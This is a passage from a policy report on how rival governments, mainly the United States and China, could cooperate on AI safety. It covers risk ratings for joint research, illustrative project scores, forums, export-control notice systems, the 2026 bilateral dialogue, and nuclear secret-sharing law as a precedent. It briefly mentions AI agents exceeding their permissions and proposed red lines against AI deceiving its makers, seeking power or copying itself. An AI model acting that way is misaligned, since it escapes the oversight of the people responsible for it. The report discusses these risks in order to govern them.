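Bucknall and colleagues then rated four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
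| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are technical procedures that confirm a claim about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. They suit international cooperation because confirming a claim doesn't improve the model, and the partners can limit the checks to facts that everyone already knows about. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification, is an exception because it could reveal properties that even the developer didn't know about. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws, to make a backdoor harder to hide.

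Shared protocols are the most suitable area for cooperation because they mostly record what the participants already know. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and an agreed threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The main danger is political, since countries sometimes use standards to help their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite standards that Chinese organisations promoted at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. World trade rules favour international standards over domestic ones, so China could justify imposing those standards on foreign companies. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception.

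A designer shouldn't reject the other two areas outright, because the risks within them vary widely. Joint research on how well monitoring systems catch misuse seems less risky than joint testing of the models themselves. Work on the basic theory of evaluation is also unlikely to reveal much about current systems.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how much capability leaked from real projects. Bucknall and colleagues drew their categories from basic game theory. They did not try to assess the benefits of each area, so a topic could score well because it achieves very little. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese expert might see different dangers in the same project.

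The Singapore document, which extends this work, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Chinese companies and universities. Casper and colleagues describe "areas of mutual interest", where developers risk little by collaborating, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Their list includes verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, though Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluations more challenging. The aircraft comparison is less convincing for evaluations of dangerous skills because, unlike air-safety tests, they could help someone build a weapon.

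The two documents share contributors, so they are not independent evidence. Bucknall contributed to the Singapore document, Mindermann was an author of one and a lead writer of the other, and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, co-wrote the earlier paper and sat on the later document's steering committee. The Chinese participants' agreement is more informative, although agreeing on research priorities does not commit anyone to sharing anything.

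RAND is more cautious and suggests that avoiding technical subjects altogether is safer. It prefers risk-management frameworks, thresholds for dangerous behaviour, and incident reporting. The United States might learn more about incident reporting than it teaches, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. But RAND's advice would exclude most research on verification, which any later agreement would need.

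Governments have been less cautious than RAND. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the US-China dialogue is meant to cover human control and a channel for warning of serious incidents, as well as the testing practices that Bessent expected to exchange. Bucknall and colleagues found testing to be one of the harder areas, so the two governments would need to choose carefully which tests to discuss. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected an incident notification system but no technological cooperation. Global Times proposes starting with incident reporting and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. These otherwise very different sources agree most on incident reporting.

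### Scoring three projects

A government can compare possible projects by scoring each one on the four risks and deciding how much each risk matters. Suppose two rivals are considering three projects: a common format for incident reports, tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and a method for confirming how much computing power a developer used. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 (no risk) to 4 (severe).

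| Project | Scored by | Global frontier | Rival's gain | Sensitive information | Openings for harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident format | Leader | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Biological tests | Leader | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Computing check | Leader | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Incident format | Follower | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Biological tests | Follower | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Computing check | Follower | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

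The leader worries most about the biological tests. Its weapons experts know which steps an attacker would find difficult, and good test questions could reveal those steps. The follower worries more about the computing check, which could show how few chips it has or whether it smuggled any in. It might also suspect a backdoor if the leader designed the equipment. The two states therefore rank these projects in opposite orders, even though both treat all four risks as equally important. A single set of ratings, like the one Bucknall and colleagues produced, can't show this disagreement.

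The order changes again when a state cares more about one risk than the others. The total is then the sum of each risk's score multiplied by its weight. The next table shows the results when one risk counts five times as much as each of the others.

| Project | Scored by | Equal weights | Openings for harm × 5 | Global frontier × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident format | Leader | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Biological tests | Leader | 10 | 14 | 18 |
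| Computing check | Leader | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Incident format | Follower | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Biological tests | Follower | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Computing check | Follower | 9 | 25 | 9 |

A leader that mainly fears sabotage now finds the computing check riskier than the biological tests. If w is the weight on openings for harm and the other weights stay at 1, the tests score 9 + w and the check scores 3 + 3w, so the order flips once w passes 3. A follower that mainly fears new dangerous capabilities now finds the tests riskier. If w is instead the weight on the global frontier, the tests score 5 + 2w and the check stays at 9, so the order flips once w passes 2. Officials should test a range of weights before they trust a ranking, especially when a small change reverses it.

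The incident format is the safest project under any of these weights, because neither of the other projects scores lower on any risk. But the best choice also depends on how much each state values the projects. Suppose both states value the format at 4, the biological tests at 8 and the computing check at 9, on the same scale as the risks. With equal weights, subtracting the risks gives net values of 2, −2 and 3 for the leader, and 2, 1 and 0 for the follower. The leader would prefer the computing check, but the format is the only project that benefits both states.

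The format's value depends on the partners sending reports. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* raises the possibility that Beijing would respond to a major security incident by closing up, as it did over COVID-19. If each state expects to hear about only half of the other's serious incidents, the format's benefit might fall from 4 to 2, leaving both states with no net gain.

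Changing the project may work better than arguing over the weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a shared research cluster could serve as a trial for verifying computing power. If the two states developed their check on such a cluster, the follower's score for sensitive information might fall from 4 to 1. Its total risk would then drop from 9 to 6, and both states would have a net benefit of 3, more than either would get from the incident format. But the benefit of 9 assumes that governments will eventually use the method in real data centres, where the follower's original worry would return.

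## Choosing partners, forum and agenda

Once two governments have picked a project, such as a common format for incident reports, they have to decide who else takes part, where to meet and what to leave off the agenda. These choices largely determine how much their technical staff can tell each other.

### Five kinds of forum

| Forum | Who attends | How it decides | What people can say there | What has come of it |
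|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks between two governments | Officials, sometimes with technical staff | Both must agree | Sensitive things, if each side accepts that the other will use them | A 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and a 2026 AI dialogue between the United States and China |
| Small group of allies | Officials and technical staff, many with security clearances | Informally, and members can often go ahead without the others | Classified information and details of unreleased models | Joint model tests and shared security advice |
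| Open multilateral body | Any government | By consensus, or by votes on texts that bind nobody | Only what the public may hear | Resolutions and principles |
| Supplier group for export controls | Governments whose companies make the goods | By consensus | Which exports a member refused, in confidence | Common control lists and shared notices of refusals |
| Unofficial dialogue | Scientists, former officials and company staff, speaking for themselves | Nobody can commit a government | Ideas that officials can't yet endorse, but no secrets | Joint statements and proposals |

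Allies can exchange the most, because they usually already have rules for handling one another's secrets. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together little more than a year after the British one opened. But an allied group learns mostly about its own members' systems. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into a foreign network, the allies would know only what they could see from outside and what the company or its government chose to tell them.

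The United Nations is at the other extreme. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI, both without a vote. Neither requires governments to disclose anything. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. By 2019 they had agreed on eleven guiding principles but no binding limits.

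### Wide membership or deep exchange

It is harder to keep secrets and change rules in a larger forum. Suppose each member has a 1% chance a year of leaking what it hears, and a 98% chance of accepting any proposed rule change. If members act independently and changes need unanimous consent, a forum with n members has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of a leak each year and a 0.98ⁿ chance of passing any given change.

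| Members | Chance of a leak | Chance that a change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 96% |
| 7 | 7% | 87% |
| 42 | 34% | 43% |
| 193 | 86% | 2% |

The percentages are invented, and real governments don't act independently. Allies tend to vote together, so a forum of 42 may behave like one of five or six, and a single determined opponent matters more than the number of members. The leak column is also of little use for judging talks between rivals. When the United States tells China something, its main worry is China itself, so a forum of two isn't automatically safe.

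Wide membership also has advantages. A format for incident reports becomes more useful with every country that adopts it, and a government that helped to write a rule is more likely to follow it. Britain hopes to get these advantages through the G20, a group of large economies whose presidency it takes over in December 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20's leaders to agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester the following November. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, an insider described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition can start without reluctant governments, but Burnham's pact would need American and Chinese approval, and without those two countries it would not cover most of the leading developers.

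Partners can be useful even if they don't build advanced models. The Netherlands trains few, but the Dutch company ASML makes equipment that chip factories depend on. El Balad's Arabic report *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* describes a joint statement in which China and the Netherlands backed a United Nations role in governing military AI. They also promised to keep talking about export controls. The Dutch foreign minister said his country makes its own decisions on such controls, and he opposed an American bill to tighten them.

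A government can use different forums for different exchanges, so that each includes only the participants it needs. It could publish the blank incident form for any country to use, send completed forms only to the countries an incident might affect, and discuss the technical causes with one or two partners. Governments that had no part in writing the form may resent it, so it makes sense to consult widely on the blank form, which contains nothing secret.

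### How supplier groups share refusals

Members of supplier groups warn each other when they refuse to export a dangerous item, because if one country keeps its refusal quiet, the buyer can try another supplier.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments. It began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A member that refuses an export of listed goods notifies the others, which have agreed to consult that member before approving an essentially identical sale. The Missile Technology Control Regime, with 35 members, has a similar practice for missiles, drones and their parts.

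The Wassenaar Arrangement asks less of its 42 members. They report refusals of ordinary dual-use goods in bulk twice a year, and refusals of more sensitive goods individually within 60 days. A member may still approve a sale that another has refused, but it must notify the others afterwards if the goods are on the sensitive list. Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, COCOM, was much stricter and let any member veto another's exports to the Soviet bloc.

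All three groups take decisions by consensus, with different results. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, consensus hasn't stopped a powerful member from getting an exception. The group's rules prohibited most nuclear sales to countries that didn't open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, but in 2008 the United States persuaded the doubtful members to exempt India. When India applied to join in 2016, China blocked consensus, and India is still not a member.

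The missile regime's consensus requirement kept in place a rule that its most powerful member, the United States, no longer wanted to follow. The rule sets a strong presumption against exporting any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States wanted to sell large drones and proposed an exception for slower ones. It couldn't get every member to agree, so in 2020 it announced that it would interpret the rule more loosely on its own.

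Russia is a member of Wassenaar, and accusations that it blocked updates led other members to act outside the group. In 2024 the United States published new controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making tools, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This was faster than waiting for Russia, but it left members with different control lists.

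The notices may be more useful for AI than the lists, because a member can send a notice without anybody's permission, while everyone has to agree before a list changes. AI companies could send each other similar notices. If a customer keeps asking a model for help growing a dangerous pathogen and the company closes the account, a warning to other companies could stop the customer from moving to a competitor. Governments could share similar warnings about buyers of chips and companies that rent computing power abroad.

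Sharing notices of refused sales would work only for things that suppliers still control, because a refusal does not stop a customer who can download a similar model's weights. A notice also reveals something about its sender, such as an intelligence source or a lost sale that a competitor might want. The nuclear and missile groups therefore ask members to consult before making a sale that another member has refused, and an AI version would need a similar promise. Members may also hesitate to send sensitive notices to a group that includes a rival.

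China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the other two. It applied to join the missile regime in 2004, but the members didn't admit it. American and Chinese engineers can't discuss safety in a supplier group that exists mainly to keep chips from China, so the two countries have needed separate talks.

### The American–Chinese talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised official talks, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and quickly lost them. The Chinese delegates dismissed the American concern about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

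American officials give several explanations for this. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials assume that any American proposal to restrict a capability is a trap. He also thinks China was concentrating on using AI in factories and other industries, so warnings about extremely advanced systems seemed less relevant there. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested. The newspaper notes that in other negotiations Beijing has claimed to be behind in order to win concessions.

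Sullivan's and Remler's accounts imply different remedies. If the Chinese delegates really found the subject remote, starting with dangers they already faced, such as AI-assisted fraud or hacking, might have gone better. If they were bargaining, a different subject wouldn't have helped much. The public evidence can't settle which account is right, because the people who have explained the failure on the record are all American.

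At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, but accounts of its scope differ. The Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, describes a narrower promise that humans would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The difference matters because command and control also includes warning systems and communications, where a military might use AI without letting it decide anything. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal". It was easier than the Geneva talks partly because neither side had to reveal anything or let the other check its compliance.

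Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but that it showed little interest. This changed in spring 2026, when the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Chow reports that Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May.

The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry placing the session under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The round also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the AI session, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from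 Taiwan.

Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning of incidents. They scheduled the next meeting for November. The Straits Times found that the two governments published similar accounts, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, while the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI".

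In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Two days later, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, welcomed dialogue but said the United States was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China.

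On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again. The new rule covered advanced chips and overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The two sides described the meeting differently. Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military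 systems.

Even the American position was unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. VOA reports that during the same visit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. It is unclear, for instance, whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to approve each strike.

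No public account of the promised November round seems to have appeared by 3 December. UDN had given its date as 27 November and said that the two teams had been discussing the agenda and participants, partly online. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the round as due that month. The governments may have met quietly, postponed the round or dropped it.

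Other official contacts were continuing. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. But on 1 December China's commerce ministry attacked the American limits on chips and remote computing, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

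### Chips, ministries and technical staff

The United States and China have had to decide whether to discuss AI safety together with export controls. A reasonable argument for combining them is that China wants chips, so the United States could offer looser controls in return for real disclosure, and withdraw the offer if China cheats.

The case against linking them is stronger for a technical exchange. Chips are far more valuable than anything an incident format could provide, so once chips are on the agenda, negotiators will spend their time on them, as they did in Geneva. A concession on chips is also hard to reverse, because China would keep any it had already received. If cooperation on safety depends on a chip deal, that cooperation will end when the deal does.

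Separation may also be easier to achieve than Geneva suggested. In 2026 China agreed to the dialogue without getting looser controls, and Xi met Trump three days after the United States tightened them. This may be partly because Mythos made the danger less theoretical. The leaders' meeting is limited evidence, since such meetings cover many subjects and China had other reasons to attend. Clear confirmation that the November round took place would be much better evidence.

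Formally, though, the two subjects aren't very separate. The dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, and Bessent leads both. Mint reports that his Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule, which the Commerce Department issued. China's commerce ministry also complains that the Treasury has imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Chinese officials who want to discuss model testing with the Treasury are therefore talking to the department that is restricting Chinese companies.

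Each choice of ministry has advantages and drawbacks. Diplomats led both delegations' work in Geneva alongside White House staff. The diplomats could discuss principles but had little authority over companies or chips. Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders, and regular trade rounds give the dialogue a timetable it might otherwise lack. But the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over tariffs could easily stop the AI talks too.

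A reasonable compromise would be for senior economic officials to open the dialogue, approve a short list of topics, and then hand it over to AI security institutes or science ministries, which would meet on their own schedule. At Shenzhen, Xi said that communication between the two countries' teams should "keep pace" with communication between their leaders, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. Neither government has published a list of the technical staff who would handle such communication on AI.

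Sending technical staff helps only if both sides do it, which didn't happen in Geneva. Each government should therefore name the people who will work on a topic before they set a date for it. If either government can't name anyone, the topic isn't ready to be scheduled.

The first topic should also be easy enough to finish. George Chen, a consultant who attended a business summit in Shenzhen, told Ng that the two governments might start with farm trade because it could show results and build trust. The AI equivalent could be an agreed list of facts to include in an incident report. Writing in Caixin, Abiri suggests the more ambitious topic of what developers must do before they release a system. That is a better second topic because it involves domestic regulation, which the two governments handle very differently.

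### Signs that a forum is failing

Governments rarely announce that a dialogue has failed, because that embarrasses everyone involved. They are more likely to let meetings slip or keep meeting without saying anything new. The two countries' talks on avoiding accidents between their armed forces at sea and in the air are a useful comparison. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November. In Shanghai they reviewed how they had followed their rules for encounters over the past year, discussed improvements, and agreed on topics for 2027.

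Officials could judge an AI forum by the same standard. After each round, one side's technical staff should have received something from the other, and the next meeting should have a date and subject. A round that achieves neither may just be a bad round, but two in a row suggest that the forum has become a formality. It is also a bad sign if delegates keep returning to a subject outside the agenda, if they get more senior while technical staff stop attending, or if the two governments publish conflicting accounts of what they agreed.

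Judged this way, the AI dialogue had a mixed record in early December 2026. It had produced an agreement to set up an incident channel and a plan to meet again. But the public didn't know whether the second session had happened, the two accounts of Shenzhen didn't match, and neither side had reported handing over any technical information. This may reflect secrecy rather than failure, which participants can judge more easily than outsiders. Participants should privately record what they receive.

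Some delays come from a country's own government. The American and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress partly to disagreements within the American administration. The administration is also divided over AI chips, and Bessent has publicly criticised the Commerce Department on the issue. A new forum wouldn't fix that kind of delay, but moving a topic to a different forum may help if the partner refuses to discuss it at all. An unofficial forum is often the easiest to arrange.

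### What unofficial talks can deliver

The best-known unofficial forum on this subject is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Its conveners include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The first meeting took place in England in October 2023, and later ones were held in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

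Each of these meetings produced a joint statement. At the first, participants asked AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These included seeking power, assisting with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, deceiving its makers, and copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice, in September 2024, participants proposed agreements between countries to prepare for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai, in July 2025, they asked governments to make red lines verifiable.

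These statements show that leading Chinese and Western scientists can agree on what to fear. But only two months after the Beijing statement, Chinese officials in Geneva dismissed runaway AI as academic. A government may take years to adopt a view held by its country's eminent scientists, or may never adopt it. The participants were also worried enough about AI to attend, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other scientists in China or the West think.

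Unofficial talks can still help prepare for official ones. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Tsinghua centre for security studies have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its members include retired generals and former diplomats, who can discuss military AI without committing their governments. The dialogue may have helped prepare the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but nobody outside the two governments can say how much. Earlier unofficial talks between American and Chinese nuclear experts served a similar purpose.

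Participants in unofficial talks can't hand over classified information or a company's unpublished test results, and they can't promise that anyone will report an incident. American participants may not know whether a Chinese professor who is close to the government is passing on an official view or offering a personal one. These talks are therefore best suited to tasks that need expertise but no secrets, such as translating technical terms, drafting an incident form, or working out which facts a verification method would have to confirm.

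Such work is more likely to be useful if officials ask for it. A government could request a draft form from an unofficial group, send an observer to the meetings, and promise to respond by a set date. The observer would also learn which foreign experts know the subject well, which would help the government choose people for an official exchange.

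## Setting the legal authority to share and the rules for handling what is shared

Only an official with legal authority can send another government a completed incident form that contains secrets, although unofficial experts can draft the blank form. To create that authority, a government has to find the laws that forbid sharing and obtain an exception to them. It then needs rules for marking the information, limiting whom the recipient may pass it to, and returning or destroying it. The United States has done this for information about nuclear weapons since the 1950s, so its nuclear law is a good example of what such rules achieve.

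### From a ban to a list of exceptions

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, and Britain expected the partnership to continue after the war. But the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* prohibited exchanges with other nations on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act also created a category of information called restricted data, on making and using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, and using that material for power. Anyone who passed on such data could go to prison for up to twenty years if they meant to give a foreign country an advantage, and could face life imprisonment or death if they meant to injure the United States.

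Restricted data was secret no matter who produced it, unless the government's Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. A private engineer's calculations could therefore be secret as soon as they existed. American law doesn't appear to treat knowledge about AI this way, except where a model's output describes nuclear weapons. An official who wants to share an AI test result has to check several laws, including those on classified information, exports and trade secrets.

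The ban didn't stop Britain from testing its own bomb in 1952. By then, *Public Law 235* (1951) had allowed some restricted data to be shared with other nations if the President made a formal determination and Congress's atomic energy committee knew about it. Later laws turned this into a list of exceptions, and exchanging restricted data outside the list remains illegal under *42 USC 2161*. The list, in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, has four main entries.

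| What the United States may share | Year | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear data, such as reactor development and safety, but no weapon designs | 1954 | Any nation with a nuclear cooperation agreement |
| Data for defence planning, training, judging enemies' weapons, and fitting warheads to missiles or aircraft | 1954, widened in 1958 | An ally that contributes materially to mutual defence |
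| Data on weapons, to improve the partner's own designs | 1958 | An ally of that kind that has already made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons |
| Data for accounting for weapons and nuclear material, or for verifying a treaty | 1994 | Any nation, if the President finds that sharing helps both countries' security |

Every exception requires a formal agreement with the partner. Unless the data is civil, the President must also find that sharing it will not create an unreasonable risk to American security.

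The 1994 exception is the best model for AI cooperation between rivals, because the partner doesn't have to be an ally. A similar AI law could let officials share with any country whatever is needed to verify an agreement or protect model weights, and reserve more sensitive knowledge for allies. Without such an exception, officials who want to work with a rival have to fit their project into rules that lawmakers wrote for cooperation with allies.

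The exception for weapon designs is a more doubtful model. Restricting it to countries that have made substantial progress limits the damage, since they learn less from American designs than a beginner would. But the restriction rewards a country for building a bomb alone. If the United States discussed a dangerous AI capability only with countries that already had it, other countries would have one more reason to develop it.

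### What the British agreement permits

Britain qualified for US help with weapon designs in 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that year. The current rules are in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024). The two governments jointly decide which information is necessary for defence planning, training and similar purposes. For weapon designs, which are more sensitive, the country that holds the information decides after consulting the other.

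Much of the text covers marking because the two countries label secrets differently. Information counts as classified if the United States marks it "Confidential" or higher, or if Britain marks it "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE" or higher. The British label has no exact American equivalent, so a separate document sets out how American officials must protect information marked this way. Each government must also notify the other when it changes its labels. AI security institutes would need a similar table of equivalents before they exchanged anything, so that a British tester would know what an American company means by "internal only".

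The agreement also covers what the recipient makes with the information. If British scientists invent something using American data, the United States generally gets the patent rights within its own territory, and Britain keeps a free licence for government use. Both governments must review any publication that draws on shared information. Partners in AI would soon face the question of derived work, because an institute that receives another country's test questions may use them to build a better test, and the supplier will want to know whether it can have that test and who else will see it.

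Some provisions of the agreement used to expire. A renewal negotiated in 2004 extended those on transferring certain materials and parts until the end of 2014 (Butler, *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement*, 2004). The next version ran until the end of 2024. The main change in the latest amendment was to remove the end date, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement* (2024), President Biden made the required finding on risk and said that helping Britain maintain a credible deterrent was in the American national interest. The amendment took effect in November 2024.

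A permanent agreement doesn't guarantee that sharing will continue. According to a memo described in Nonpro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), the United States withdrew help on everything except basic technology between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had halted weapons tests. The agreement stayed in force throughout, but it allowed American officials to share without requiring them to, and Britain had less to offer in return.

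For AI, a government could make the legal authority permanent and put an expiry date on the list of what staff may share. Negotiators would not have to reopen the whole agreement every few years, but someone would still have to check whether a test method that was harmless a year ago could now help attackers.

### How negative guidance got round the law

France had its own bomb by 1960 but did not get the same help from the United States. It signed a narrower agreement in 1961, on subjects such as training and military planning, which fell out of use after France left NATO's military command in 1966. In December 1969 French officials asked the Pentagon for help with their missiles. President Richard Nixon was sympathetic, and in 1971 he approved what his advisers called "minimal aid", which allowed American engineers to help improve France's existing missiles but not develop new ones.

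The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* reconstructs the arrangement from declassified American documents. The French sent summaries of their technical problems, and the Americans replied with advice. Separate talks on nuclear weapons safety began once officials had won over the congressional committee on atomic energy. In those talks, American staff could explain the principles of permissive action links but not the details. Each French question also revealed something about French weapons, which was one reason American officials wanted the safety talks.

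By 1973 France also wanted help with warheads, and its defence minister, Robert Galley, asked for "negative guidance" on the trigger of a new one. The French would describe the designs they were considering, and the Americans would tell them which ones were mistakes. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling Galley, "We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'" Kissinger apparently believed this didn't need Congress's consent, because no American design would change hands.

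That reasoning is weak, because a yes or no answer can carry a lot of information. Suppose French engineers have eight possible designs, only one works, and each takes a year to test. Testing them in random order takes 4.5 years on average. One answer that eliminates four of the designs cuts the average to 2.5 years, and three well-chosen answers identify the right design immediately. With n yes or no answers, the recipient can pick out one possibility from 2ⁿ, so twenty answers can distinguish among about a million. The recipient must already have good candidates, so this helps an advanced partner much more than a beginner.

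It isn't clear when the United States began giving this guidance or how much it gave, and the French documents remain closed. In 1975 an American official told the French that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed the programme in his 1989 article "The Covert French Connection", for which he interviewed more than 100 former officials. Tertrais notes in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing also mentioned the technique in his memoirs.

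Ullman thought the cooperation had "almost certainly" broken the law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the White House denied this and said the exchanges followed the 1961 agreement, which the two governments had revived in 1972 and widened in 1985. Ullman conceded that most of the exchanges avoided actual weapon design. The dispute is hard to settle from outside because some of the help may never have been written down. His sources doubted that anyone knew what American scientists had told French colleagues over lunch and dinner.

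AI experts could easily give negative guidance, which is advice about what doesn't work. If a foreign colleague describes three ways to protect a model and an American engineer remarks that two of them failed in his own laboratory, the engineer has saved the colleague months of work without handing over a file. A government might want to provide exactly this help, but the rules should cover answers and comments as well as documents. Staff should also record the questions they answer, so that the government can see how much it has given away over a year.

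### Originator control and the third-party rule

Under the Mutual Defence Agreement, Britain may not pass American information to another country unless the United States authorises it and confirms that its own law would allow the transfer. The only major exception for information is when the United States has already told Britain that it shared the same information with that country. The need for American consent is a form of originator control, the rule that whoever supplied information decides who else may see it. Intelligence services apply the same idea through the third-party rule, under which a service may not pass on a foreign partner's report without that partner's consent.

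The rule encourages sharing because the supplier has to trust only one recipient. Without it, a British official deciding whether to tell Washington about a source would have to consider every country that Washington might tell. But the limits have to accompany the information. In 2002 American officials detained a Canadian citizen, Maher Arar, in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A public inquiry in Canada later found that Canadian police had given American agencies information about him, some of it wrong, without attaching the usual written limits on its use.

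The same rule can block an urgent warning. If American testers tell British officials that a model can break into a certain kind of hospital system, and the officials know that Danish hospitals use that system, they have to ask Washington before they warn Denmark. Consent is harder to get when an assessment combines reports from several countries, since any of them can refuse. Intelligence agencies partly solve this by writing two versions of a report, a full one and a shorter one that omits the source and can be passed on more widely. AI testers could do the same by separating the warning from the method that produced it.

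Originator control can also keep information from the recipient's own parliament and courts. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the government could withhold a list of American search terms from a parliamentary inquiry, because releasing it without American consent could damage cooperation between the intelligence services. In 2010, however, English judges ordered publication of a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The UK Parliament then passed a law in 2013 that made such disclosures less likely. Partners in an AI exchange should therefore tell each other in advance which courts, legislators and freedom of information laws could override a promise of secrecy.

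The supplier may never learn that a partner broke the rule. The United States and France promised not to tell third parties about their safety talks, but American officials kept Britain informed. As a precaution, a supplier can give each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. This works for long documents but hardly at all for a test score.

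### Getting information back

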